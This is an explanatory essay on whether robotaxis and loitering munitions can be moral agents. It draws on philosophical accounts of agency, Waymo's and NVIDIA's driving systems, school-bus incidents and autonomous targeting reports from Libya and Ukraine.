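# Can Current Autonomous Vehicles and Drones Be Moral Agents?

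## What is a moral agent, and why ask whether a machine is one?

A moral agent is a being, such as a competent adult, whose actions others can judge right or wrong as its own, and which can answer for them. When an adult driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, people say that the driver did wrong, ask for an explanation, and may blame or punish the driver. If a falling branch causes the same injury, people may regret it, but they don't hold the branch responsible. Whether a machine is like the driver or the branch in this respect has become a practical question, because self-driving vehicles and military drones now do things that would count as moral choices if a person did them.

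Robotaxis and loitering munitions are two concrete examples of machines to ask this question about. A robotaxi is a driverless passenger car that operates in a defined area. A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target. Both are narrow systems, meaning machines built for one kind of task. A thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off, is also a narrow system, and it is a useful comparison because hardly anyone is tempted to blame one.

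### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

An agent is something that acts. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents but not trees, because a dog performs acts, while growing leaves is not an act. People and dogs are both agents on this account, although only people deliberate about reasons. A moral agent is also accountable, meaning that it has duties and others may evaluate its behaviour against them.

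Himma reports a general view that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires concepts such as "obligatory" and "permissible", and a grasp of basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people intentionally without some justification. The agent must also recognize which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases. Someone who could recite the rule against killing but didn't see that it applies to firing a loaded gun at a person's head would not be a moral agent.

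A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can act morally itself. A competent adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient. An infant is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, because it can be wronged by neglect but cannot itself do wrong. A dog is also a patient, and it is an agent in Himma's sense, though only a minority of philosophers think that any animal acts morally. A company is harder to classify. It signs contracts and adopts policies, and some philosophers count it as a moral agent because its decision-making is organised. But it has no feelings to hurt, so the claim that one can wrong the company itself, apart from its people, needs a separate argument.

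These examples may suggest that every moral agent must first be a moral patient. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) finds that this is the common view but sees no obvious reason why it must be true. If Semler is right to leave the question open, the fact that nobody can wrong a robotaxi is not enough to rule it out as a moral agent.

Semler distinguishes eight things that philosophers have meant by "moral agent", including having obligations, deserving praise and blame, and merely being competent in moral matters. According to Brey (2014), moral agents in the standard sense are beings that can act morally and that others expect to do so. Some researchers who build machines use "artificial moral agent" much more loosely, for any system that works in morally sensitive settings or behaves as if it were moral. Semler calls such uses "separatist" because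 they set aside the philosophical concept, and warns that people may come to assume that a machine with this label really is a moral agent.

### Acting, acting wrongly and deserving blame

Asking whether a robotaxi is a moral agent combines three questions: whether the car acts at all, whether people can morally judge its acts as its own, and whether they can fairly blame it. The car is a moral agent in the full sense only if the answer to all three is yes.

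Something can cause harm without acting. In Semler's example, a pedestrian slips on a piece of ice and is injured. The injury is bad, but the ice did nothing wrong because it did not act. A machine can also malfunction without doing anything morally wrong. When people say that a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean that it is failing to perform its function. A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze is wrong in this sense.

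An act can also be wrong without the person who did it being fully to blame. A child who punches a classmate does something wrong, but adults do not hold the child responsible as they would hold each other. A man coerced into stealing a colleague's dog also acts wrongly, though he may deserve no blame. Semler therefore distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, who can also be culpable for their actions.

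One objection is that the child is just responsible to a lesser degree, so no separate category is needed. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees but openness to moral judgement does not. Another objection is that adults call the punch wrong only to teach the child. But people say the same of children they will never meet, and of psychopaths whom no lesson will improve. This reply is more persuasive than the one about degrees, since children seem to grow into moral judgement gradually and Semler concedes that the boundaries are vague. Himma's account leaves no room for a separate category, because it holds that whatever is subject to moral standards is already accountable under them. The disagreement matters for machines because on Semler's account someone could consistently say that a loitering munition had itself acted wrongly and still refuse to blame it, which Himma's account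 rules out.

Three capacities recur in arguments about what these judgements require.

- Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the being in question.
- Moral understanding is grasping why an act is right or wrong, beyond classifying it correctly.
- Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act differently when the reasons differ.

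Philosophers disagree about which of these capacities a moral agent must have. Himma thinks that accountability requires consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Semler denies that consciousness is necessary but holds that responsible moral agency requires the other two capacities.

### Autonomy in the engineer's sense

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it operates for some time without direct human control. This use of the word does not imply free will, and it differs greatly from autonomy in Kant's ethics. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) describes Kant's moral agent as someone capable of giving the moral law to himself.

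A wind-up toy mouse has a little engineering autonomy because, once released, it crosses the floor with nobody steering. A remotely piloted military drone is far more sophisticated but may have less autonomy. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, classes the Predator drone as a "telerobot", a machine that makes only minimal decisions. The operator supplies the intelligence and, with it, the moral reasoning. Sullins also worries that distance from the fighting may make it easier for the operator to decide to harm someone. A drone that flies itself along a stored route has more autonomy than the Predator, but possibly no more moral agency than the mouse. If it hits an airliner, few people would hold the drone accountable. The same aircraft can become a telerobot in mid-flight, when an operator takes over the controls for the last stage of an attack.

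Sullins treats autonomy in this engineering sense as necessary for moral agency. A puppet, for example, cannot answer for what the puppeteer makes it do. But he denies that autonomy is sufficient, since bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses all operate without anyone's direct control. If a robotaxi drives with no one at the wheel, we know where the control lies at that moment, but not whether the car does anything for which it could answer.

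### Moor's four grades of ethical agent

A scale of ethical sophistication might work better than a scale of autonomy. Moor (2006) proposed one with four grades in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, and it is still a common reference point. The examples below come from his later, more popular article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

| Grade | What puts something there | Example |
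|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its operation has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them | A digital watch that helps its owner to be on time |
| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has safety or security considerations built in | A cash machine that checks the available funds and pays out the right sum |
| Explicit ethical agent | It identifies ethical information, weighs it and works out what to do in varied situations | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before acting |
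| Full ethical agent | It makes such judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | No existing machine; Moor's example is a normal adult human |

Intentionality, in the last row, means that beliefs and desires are about something. A machine can belong to more than one grade, and each of the lower grades has unethical counterparts. For example, a computer that sends spam because of a virus is an implicit *unethical* agent.

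Czyszczoń, applying the scale in 2025, classes autonomous vehicles as implicit agents because their good behaviour comes from safety constraints, not from deliberation about values. Czyszczoń regards explicit agents as still largely a research programme. Two of the better-known prototypes are "Jeremy" and "W.D."

Moor uses the word "agent" loosely in the lower half of the table. A watch does not act in Himma's sense, so calling it an ethical impact agent means only that its effects matter. Moor describes explicit agents, the third grade, as acting *from* ethics rather than merely in accordance with it, which is a strong claim because it attributes the ethical judgement to the machine. But he does not go as far as blaming them. He says that people could hold such robots causally responsible and then repair or reprogram them, which is also how people treat other faulty machines. Only the full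 ethical agent clearly meets the definition of a moral agent given above.

### The tool view and its critics

On the tool view, the user or the designer is the only agent, and the machine is the instrument that person uses. This view rests on what Sullins calls the user, tool and victim model, in which a person who uses a technology to harm a victim is blamed for the harm. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) similarly distinguishes AI systems as objects that people make and use from AI systems as subjects, which raise ethical questions in their own right.

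*Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior* (St Amant, Brewer and Fields, 2018) defends a version of the tool view. It is a technical note from the US Army Research Laboratory and does not state official Army policy. The note endorses the roboticist Ronald Arkin's earlier verdict that the robot is "off the hook regarding responsibility" and gives two arguments for it.

Their first argument concerns a hypothetical man, John, who chooses freely and knows right from wrong but cannot care about anything. People would worry about John even if he had a clean record. Punishment might change what he does next, but he would not care about being held accountable. Today's robots are in the same position because they cannot care about anything either.

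The other argument concerns identity: it can be hard to establish which robot is to blame. If investigators asked a robot to explain a bad act, it might truthfully output that it is an exact copy of the culprit, that it now runs a newer version of the software, or that its controller is on a server farm and uses sources shared with other robots. Similarly, if a robotaxi company updates its whole fleet after one car injures someone, and the update counts as a response to blame, then most of the cars blamed have injured nobody.

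The identity argument shows that a single vehicle would be a strange thing to blame. It is weaker against the idea that the agent is the fleet or its shared software. Sullins recommends this approach, assessing machines that work together as a group, as we do with groups of people. The argument about caring depends on what accountability requires, which is one of the points in dispute.

Sullins attacks the tool view with the example of a guide dog. If technology is the shaping of nature to human ends, a trained dog is a technology, yet people praise the dog as well as the trainer. He admits that no robot comes near a guide dog in cognitive ability and claims only that some robots have more in common with the dog than with a hammer. But he compares machines in policing and war to guard dogs, and there he assigns most of the praise or blame to owners and operators. His position on whom to blame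 today is therefore close to the view he criticises. Brey takes a middle position, arguing that we can recognise the important moral roles artifacts play without calling them moral agents.

Sullins describes four philosophical positions on whether machines can be moral agents. Daniel Dennett thinks they are not moral agents yet, but that a machine could be culpable once it has beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Selmer Bringsjord thinks they never will be, because a robot does only what its program, or some random element in the program, makes it do. Joseph Emile Nadeau thinks only machines can be moral agents, because only a strictly logical reasoner acts freely and people are not built that way. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think machines can already be moral agents in a limited sense, based on a "mindless morality" that requires no mental states. Sullins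 builds on their position.

### What hangs on the answer

The philosophers Behdadi and Munthe find the debate over whether machines are moral agents conceptually confused and of little practical use. They would rather ask how, and how far, to include machines in human practices that normally assume responsible participants. Their question suits a road regulator, who can license a robotaxi without a theory of agency. It helps less with blame, because whether we should blame a machine depends partly on whether it can answer for what it does.

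Whether a machine is a moral agent matters most obviously for blame. If a robotaxi that injures a pedestrian is a tool, all the blame falls on people, whether they work for the operating company or its suppliers or were on the street. If the robotaxi is a moral agent, it might bear some of the blame, and those people might bear less. Czyszczoń reports the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's warning that designers could benefit from this shift. Blame may also seem due when nobody can fairly bear it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

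The answer also matters for design. Moor wants researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents because he thinks full ones are too ambitious for now and implicit ones are "too little". Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to current AI systems, even when their outputs are accurate, because mere behaviour then replaces what should have been a moral action. If Semler is right, a good safety record would not by itself justify letting a car decide whom to endanger in an emergency.

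The question is more pressing for weapons. St Amant and colleagues summarise the American military's account of the law of war, under which the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, and attackers must take feasible precautions to reduce it. The Army trains soldiers to make these judgements by weighing the rules, the likely effects and the circumstances. A loitering munition can strike some time after launch, when the street below may have changed. If the munition cannot make that judgement as its own, a person has to make it beforehand, knowing less about who will be there.

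## How do today's autonomous vehicles and drones decide what to do?

A robotaxi drives by repeating a cycle many times a second. It senses its surroundings, identifies the objects in them, predicts how they will move, chooses a path and steers along it. A loitering munition runs a similar cycle that ends in a strike. Engineers call the choice of a path or target a decision, meaning only that the software selected one of several options.

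### From sensors to steering

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has described its system in some detail. Suppose one of its cars is driving down a residential street when a child runs out from between two parked cars.

The car's sensors first detect the child. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures three-dimensional shape with lasers, cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The car also has a detailed map, so its computer can focus on whatever the map doesn't contain, such as the child.

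The software then has to work out what the sensors have detected. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component called the sensor fusion encoder, which combines the readings over time and produces labelled objects. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov uses the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car to explain why this component has to be fast. The labels also have to be right. Before an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018, its software kept changing its classification of her.

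Another component, the world decoder, predicts what each road user will do next, for example whether the child will stop or keep running. It also generates trajectories, which specify where the car will be at each moment over the next few seconds, so braking and swerving are different trajectories. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and provides a safeguard if the trajectory risks a collision. The car then converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, brakes and motor.

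A thermostat only compares one reading with one threshold, while the robotaxi selects its output partly by predicting what would follow from each option. But none of the robotaxi's steps requires a concept of moral wrong. The software needs to detect that an option would probably cause a collision and rank that option below the others, and it can do that without representing why hitting a child is bad.

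### How a number can settle who bears a risk

A planner, the part of the software that chooses the path, often ranks the trajectories by giving each one a score and choosing the lowest. The following invented example uses far fewer terms than a real planner, but it shows how a score can settle a moral question.

A pedestrian has stepped into the road, and the car can either brake or swerve. Each path's score is 1,000 times the pedestrian's risk of injury, plus 1,000 times the passenger's risk of injury, plus a figure for discomfort.

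| Path | Risk to pedestrian | Risk to passenger | Discomfort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Swerve | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 5 |

Braking has the lower score, so the car brakes. Now suppose the street and the estimated risks stay the same, but the engineers halve the weight given to the passenger's risk, from 1,000 to 500. Braking then scores 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 and swerving scores 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 3, so the car swerves.

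If *w* is the passenger's weight, braking scores 3 + 0.001*w* and swerving scores 1 + 0.004*w*, so the choice switches when *w* is about 667. Raising the weight from 600 to 700 would therefore move risk from the passenger to the pedestrian, though an engineer might think of the change as fine-tuning. The discomfort term also involves a moral judgement, because one unit of discomfort counts as much as a one-in-a-thousand risk of injury.

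A different risk estimate can have the same effect as a different weight. If the software estimated the passenger's risk from swerving at 0.0025 instead of 0.004, swerving would score 3.5, and the car would swerve even with the original weights.

Some researchers have tried to make these trade-offs explicit. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a planner that combines scores for each possible trajectory's risk, mobility and comfort. The risk score is a weighted sum based on four principles: minimise total risk, spread risk equally, protect whoever is worst off, and give less consideration to road users who are responsible for the risk. This makes the ethical assumptions easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the weights.

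*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that recent planners that minimise risk assess it only from the vehicle's own perspective, and that the risk from other road users' perspectives is generally different. A car could therefore choose the path it calculates to be safest even when another path would be safer for the cyclist beside it.

In the invented example, the engineers clearly made the trade-off, since they picked the weights. When the weights come from training, it is harder to say who made it.

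### Learned driving models

In the older, modular design, separate programs handled perception, prediction and planning, and engineers specified what each passed to the next. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *EMMA* that this design makes individual modules easier to debug, but the connections between them may not suit situations the engineers did not foresee. An end-to-end system instead learns to turn sensor data directly into driving.

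EMMA is a research model from Waymo built on Gemini, Google's large language model. It receives camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions, and outputs the car's future positions as text. It learns to plan from recordings of where cars went next, so nobody has to enter a weight for the passenger. If drivers in the recordings usually braked where they could have swerved, the model will tend to brake too, and the trade-off will be encoded somewhere in its billions of learned parameters. Hwang and colleagues list several obstacles to using EMMA on real roads, including its heavy computing needs and its inability to use lidar or radar.

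Newer models also produce a written reason for what they do. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one of these vision-language-action models, which take in images and produce both text and movement. The model uses about two seconds of driving history to generate a short explanation and then a path for roughly the next six seconds, all within 99 milliseconds. NVIDIA trained it on explanations that link a driving decision to its causes, some written by people and many generated by other AI models. In simulations of difficult scenarios, it left the road 35% less often than a version that output only a path, and had 25% fewer close encounters with other road users.

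People still chose some of the numbers. In the last stage of training, NVIDIA scored the model's paths with a formula that can be written as

*a* × (squared distance from an expert driver's path) + *b* × (1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0) + *c* × (jerk),

where jerk is abrupt change in acceleration and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. Training penalises paths that do badly on these terms. The formula has no separate entries for passengers and pedestrians, and the collision term is the same whatever the car hits. A preference between the two could still emerge from the expert driving that the model imitates, without anyone having chosen it.

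Waymo uses a hybrid system in which a vision-language model supplies "hints", because Waymo has found such models too slow for real-time control and too limited in spatial awareness to drive on their own. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire, the model can signal that the car should turn around, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, says competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot hit "refresh". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, and Understanding AI finds Waymo's system closer to those of Tesla and Wayve than people tend to assume.

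A driving model that outputs "slowing for the pedestrian" seems to be acting for a reason. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether such stated reasons affect the path a model plans. They edited the reasons generated by four models and measured how far each planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of rewording a reason without changing its meaning, and compared the remainder with how far the path moved when the model received no camera images.

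For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by only about 3% of that comparison figure on average. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler moved it by about 16%, so having some text mattered more than what the text meant. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, was more sensitive to meaning, with shifts of 14% to 19%. But in scenes where its text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases. The measure may explain part of this mismatch, since a car that briefly shifts left to pass an obstacle can end up back in the middle of its lane.

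AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes, even though changing the meaning of its text had little effect on the path. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path both depend on the same images and instructions, so they agree without one causing the other. Similarly, Hwang and colleagues found that having EMMA give its rationale before or after the path made no significant difference to quality. A model's written reason is therefore poor evidence of why the car slowed, although the model may still have responded to a pedestrian in the image.

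### What the cars learn after deployment

A robotaxi's behaviour changes after it enters service, but by Waymo's account the learning takes place at the company rather than in the car. An AI "critic" searches driving logs for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, retrains the driving model on them, tests the result in simulation and releases the new software once it has passed a safety review. The model also learns by trial and error in the simulator, where it receives rewards and penalties.

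An update can also make the cars worse. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains why its cars drove past stopped school buses. American law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other vehicles' behaviour in a new way. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were stopping for one, now detected that they might be in its way, so they drove past the flashing lights to clear its path.

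The cars already had the feature for not impeding buses before the update. The update changed only the predictions, much as a lower risk estimate made the invented car swerve. The cars had detected the bus and had a rule about stopping for it, but nothing connected the rule to its purpose. A person who understood that the bus had stopped to protect children would be unlikely to drive past it to get out of its way.

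Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions related to this behaviour. By 17 November 2025 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritise moving out of the way over staying put, but the violations continued. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall, and had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update.

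### What remote staff do

Robotaxis have no driver, but they can receive remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. By contrast, the operator of the remotely piloted drone in the previous section both makes the judgements and controls the drone.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how remote assistance failed in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past the bus.

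The remote assistant gave the wrong answer to the right question from the software. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so drivers who know what a school bus is for don't always stop for one. But the car had no way to overrule the assistant because a mistake might kill a child. A new driver whose instructor said it was fine to go could have looked again and refused. The case also shows that "the car's decision" may include a human decision that nobody on the street can see. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

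### A collision near a school

On 23 January 2026, another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue of traffic and ran across the road in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries.

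Waymo, quoted by Blad, says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are correct, the car did very well in the last second or so. But the comparison is with a driver "in this same situation", which appears to mean one already passing the queue at the same speed. It doesn't show whether a careful driver, seeing a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, would have been going more slowly to begin with. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at these times.

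After the collision, the car stayed where it was. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it remained until the police came. We would expect a human driver who had just injured a child to do these things, check on her, and perhaps apologise. Although the car was driving itself, people had to do most of this.

Two incidents are too few to show how safe the cars are overall. According to company figures in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), Waymo's cars had between 82% and 92% fewer crashes, depending on the type of crash, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Those figures cover more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. A peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers an earlier 56.7 million miles and reports 92% fewer crashes that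 injured pedestrians. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and the choice of human benchmark affects the result, but the differences are large. Robotaxis can evidently prevent many injuries while still making mistakes that would seem bizarre in a person.

### The Moral Machine experiment

One proposal for setting the weights is to find out what the public would choose. The best-known attempt is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., *Nature*, 2018). Visitors to a website chose whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in nine ways, including species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

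The Moral Machine website collected almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, from people in 233 countries and territories. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences varied by region. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. Participants chose to visit the site, and young men were overrepresented, so the results are not representative of any country's population. The experiment also found a preference for sparing people of high status, but the fact that a majority prefers this does not mean a car should act on it.

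A more basic objection is that real planners do not face these choices. The participants knew who would die and that nothing could prevent a death. A planner works with uncertain classifications and small probabilities, as in the scoring example, and it can usually brake. It also cannot reliably tell a doctor from a burglar. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argues that the ethics of self-driving cars should focus on mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view. The school bus and Santa Monica cases support him, since neither involved choosing a victim and the important questions were when to wait and how fast to drive.

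Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who helped design the Moral Machine experiment, reply that ordinary driving distributes risk even when no single trip involves a dilemma. A car that passes between a lorry and a cyclist can leave more room on one side or the other. This will probably make no difference on any one occasion, but over millions of trips it will affect how many cyclists and passengers die. This is a good argument for caring about the weights given to different people's safety, but a weaker one for taking those weights from the Moral Machine, because its participants were not asked how much extra risk to a passenger would be worth a little more room for a cyclist.

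### How a loitering munition selects and strikes a target

A loitering munition flies to an area and searches it with a camera or another sensor. Recognition software then compares what the sensor detects with the kinds of target it was built to find. The software or an operator selects one of the matches, and the munition dives at it and explodes. The most important moral detail is where in this sequence a person approves the strike.

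The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, needs human approval only before launch. It then searches for enemy radar emissions and attacks a source that matches its stored list. Its successor, the Harop, sends video to an operator, who can choose the target and call off the attack. In many newer drones, the operator selects a target on a screen and software steers the drone through the final stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link, which is usually called terminal guidance. The operator may then be unable to stop the attack if a civilian walks into view.

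Recognition software raises the same problem as the robotaxi's weights. Suppose a munition may attack anything it classifies as a tank with at least 90% confidence. Lowering the threshold to 70% would make it miss fewer tanks but hit more tractors. The threshold reflects a judgment about how many mistakes are acceptable, which the munition did not make. Even a classifier that identified tanks perfectly would not establish whether the crew was trying to surrender or whether the expected harm to people nearby was excessive.

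### Autonomous targeting in Libya and Ukraine

The most widely reported case of a drone choosing its own targets comes from Libya. In 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating soldiers and convoys. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

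The panel did not say that a robot had killed someone on its own initiative, although many news stories took its report to describe the first such killing. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Neither this denial, which STM had an obvious reason to make, nor the company's advertising of the drone's autonomous features is evidence of what happened in Libya. The panel's report is good evidence that the drones were there, but weak evidence that any of them selected a human target.

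There is much more evidence from Ukraine, most of it about terminal guidance, or autonomous navigation in the last part of the flight. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that Ukrainian drones were partly autonomous and that people still made the decision to strike. She reported that terminal guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%. Much of the difference is due to jamming, since a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is much harder to stop. The technology has also spread beyond prototypes. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year.

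Claims of fuller autonomy are harder to check. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had already carried out some attacks without human oversight, but this claim comes from the drone's maker. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and described the computer found inside it. The hardware suggests that the drone could run recognition software, but it does not show whether a person had approved the targets that these drones hit.

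Even with good access, investigators may struggle to tell whether an operator or the software picked the target. A loitering munition usually destroys its computer when it strikes, and footage of the final dive can look the same in either case. The best evidence would be the settings and communication logs, which armies have little reason to publish.

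## Can a machine without a mind be a moral agent?

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) argues that an agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, a view it calls "mind-less morality". Its theory rests on the idea that whether something is an agent depends on which of its features one observes. A loitering munition, for example, can seem to attack by itself on video, while its communication logs show an operator choosing the target. If the theory is right, a robotaxi could be a moral agent even though its software has no concept of moral wrong.

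### One car, three descriptions

A level of abstraction is the set of observable features chosen to describe a system. Floridi and Sanders explain this with a conversation about an object that we cannot see. Anne, a collector who might buy it, notes that it has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage when not in use and has had only one owner. Ben, who likes to tinker, notes that the engine is not the original, the body has new paint and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, notes that the old engine consumed too much, the market value is stable and the spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car, although it could be a motorcycle or an aeroplane.

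Each of them uses a different list of observables. An observable is a variable with a defined range of values, together with a statement of the feature it represents, such as the number of previous owners. A level of abstraction is a finite list of at least one observable, and the description it yields is a model of the system. If a fourth person, Delia, attends to everything on both Anne's and Ben's lists, her level is more concrete, or "lower", than Anne's because it includes details that Anne leaves out.

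None of these models is the one true model, but some are better than others. People can rank levels by, for example, how informative they are or how well they fit the data. A buyer who recorded only the colour of the paint would be using a poor level. *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) defends an "epistemological" version of the method, in which levels belong to our ways of knowing a system and need not be layers of the system itself.

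The method is meant to help with words that are hard to define. Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence by specifying what a judge would observe, a typed conversation, and asking what a computer would have to do to pass as intelligent at that level. Floridi and Sanders treat "agent" the same way.

### States, transitions and the three criteria

A system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment. A transition is a change from one state to another. It is external if it takes input from the environment or gives output to it, and internal otherwise. Whether a transition counts as internal or external also depends on the description. If an observer records a car's speed but not the position of the accelerator, the car seems to speed up by itself. If the observer records the accelerator too, the same event appears as a response to the driver's foot.

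At a very abstract level, anything that starts a change in something else would be an agent, including an earthquake. Floridi and Sanders think this definition is too broad, so they add three criteria.

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act upon each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change state without a stimulus, through an internal transition.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change its transition rules, the rules by which it changes state.

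An adult human meets all three criteria, and a rock meets none of them over any short period. A pendulum meets only the autonomy criterion, since it keeps swinging with nobody touching it. This sense of "autonomy" is therefore even less demanding than the engineer's.

Adaptability is the hardest to define, because it requires a distinction between changing state and changing the rules. Floridi and Sanders use the example of Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the person running Menace finds the box for the current position and takes a bead at random. If Menace loses, the person removes a bead for each move it made, so those moves become less likely. After a draw, the person adds beads for the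 moves it made, and after a win adds more. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Someone who watches a single game can see that Menace is interactive and autonomous, but can't see it learn. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at this level Menace is also adaptive and therefore an agent. Someone who can look inside the boxes and read the instructions sees that the rule was always "draw a bead at random from the right box". Only the number of beads changed, and the beads are part of Menace's state, so at this level Menace isn't adaptive and therefore isn't an agent.

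Floridi and Sanders accept all of these verdicts. They think the tournament level is appropriate for modern commercial software because users cannot read the code. Oddly, this implies that a company could make its product an agent by keeping the code secret, and end its agency by publishing the code, without changing what the product does. They could reply that secrecy affects only which description users can give. But then the verdict is as much about users' access to the code as about the machine.

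### A thermostat, a robotaxi and a fleet

The three criteria give the following results for the machines introduced earlier, on the descriptions in the left-hand column.

| System, and what the observer can see | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: room temperature and heating | Yes | No | No |
| Robotaxi with fixed software: its behaviour in traffic | Yes | Yes | No |
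| Loitering munition with fixed software: its flight and strike | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robotaxi fleet retrained on its own data: a year of behaviour in traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same fleet: behaviour, learned parameters and training procedure | Yes | Yes | No |

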